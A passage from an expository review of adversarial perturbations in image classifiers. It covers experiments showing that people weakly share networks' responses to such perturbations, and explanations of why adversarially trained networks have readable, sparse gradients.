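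Their later experiments avoid this problem. In one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelette photograph was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions were about which version looked more like a cat, and others about which looked more like a truck. The photograph shows neither, so the omelette cannot guide the choice. A general preference for the less distorted version cannot explain the result, because answers about the same pair differed depending on the question.

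People tended to choose the version that the networks would have chosen, and the effect grew with the size of the perturbation. The effect was still detectable when no colour value changed by more than 2, but people then chose that version only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

These perturbations came from a group of networks, so, like the averages, they favour patterns that networks share. Veerabadran and colleagues also tested perturbations from single networks. People agreed with the attack 51.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 52.5% for a transformer-style network. So people respond to something in even a single network's perturbations, but very weakly.

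When people compared the two kinds of perturbations directly, they more often chose the transformer-style network's as closer to the target class. Those perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people's choices correlated slightly with the strength of the edges. The researchers conclude that both people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images.

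An older dispute concerns images that look plainly strange to people, such as television static or collages, but that a network labels with confidence. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* showed that people can often predict the network's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement was weak, partly reflected guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. This criticism applies less to the omelette experiment, where both versions look almost identical and the question determines which answer counts as agreement.

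### Why robust networks have readable gradients

People can often interpret the gradients of adversarially trained networks without any averaging. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes these gradients as visually sharper and sparser than those of ordinary networks. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of robust face-recognition networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

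Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this with the thin sheet of natural images that the dimpled manifold model also uses. Split the gradient of an output $f$ into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. If one adds very weak random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image, the expected squared change in the output is

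$$\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2 = \sigma^2 \|\nabla_{on} f\|^2 + \sigma^2 \|\nabla_{off} f\|^2$$

If noise perpendicular to the sheet of natural images barely changes a network's output, the network's gradient must lie mostly along the sheet. Moving along the sheet turns one natural-looking image into another, so such a gradient should look meaningful.

Robust training favours this outcome even though it penalises sensitivity in every direction. A network needs some sensitivity along the sheet to tell real images apart, so reducing it lowers accuracy. Reducing sensitivity perpendicular to the sheet does not, if natural images do not vary in that direction. Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the best possible classifier would respond only to the parts of an image that bear on the label, not to the background. This fits the BlockMNIST result, in which robust networks ignored the uninformative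 patch.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the account. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity perpendicular to the sheet fell first, and the gradients began to resemble the directions in which a diffusion model would move an image to make it more natural. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the sheet also fell, and both accuracy and the resemblance declined. Gradients are therefore most readable in moderately robust networks.

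Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, generated digits that lie on an exactly known 10-dimensional sheet in a 1,024-dimensional space and measured how well gradients align with it. The part of the gradient along the sheet averaged 0.68 of the full gradient's length for a robust network and 0.31 for an ordinary one, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. They also showed people the two parts of various saliency maps side by side, and people judged the part along the sheet more meaningful in all 580 comparisons.

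For photographs, researchers have to estimate the sheet, so fine texture that predicts the class may again end up in the "perpendicular" part. If it does, suppressing that part lowers accuracy. Under this explanation, a robust network then loses useful fine detail but keeps the larger patterns that people recognise.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why the gradients are sparse. In a linear model, the damage from an attack that may change every pixel is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Training against the attack therefore acts like a penalty on that sum, which favours a few large weights over many small ones. Suppose a signal appears with strength 1 in one pixel and 0.5 in another, and the weighted total has to be 1. The weights $(1, 0)$ have an absolute sum of 1, and $(0.8, 0.4)$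 have a sum of 1.2, so the penalty favours using one pixel. A penalty on the squared weights would favour using both, because the squares sum to 1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. As the numbers of images and hidden units grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier that has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and overall complexity among the most accurate classifiers possible. The proof uses a training objective that only approximates ordinary adversarial training, but the two gave very similar results in experiments.

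But sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. Robust training against perturbations of limited Euclidean length penalises the gradient's Euclidean length, and this penalty does not favour sparse gradients. Yet Srinivas and colleagues, Bordt and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues all found more meaningful gradients after this training.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to guide changes to an image because these networks' gradients tend to follow natural variation. But the patterns people can recognize are not necessarily the ones another network learns most from, since a robust network's perturbations did far worse than an ordinary network's in the fixed-shift experiment.

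Salvatore and colleagues sampled images from the class regions of the most robust networks. The images began to match human perception only for the few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions, so readable gradients do not mean that a robust network's classes match people's.
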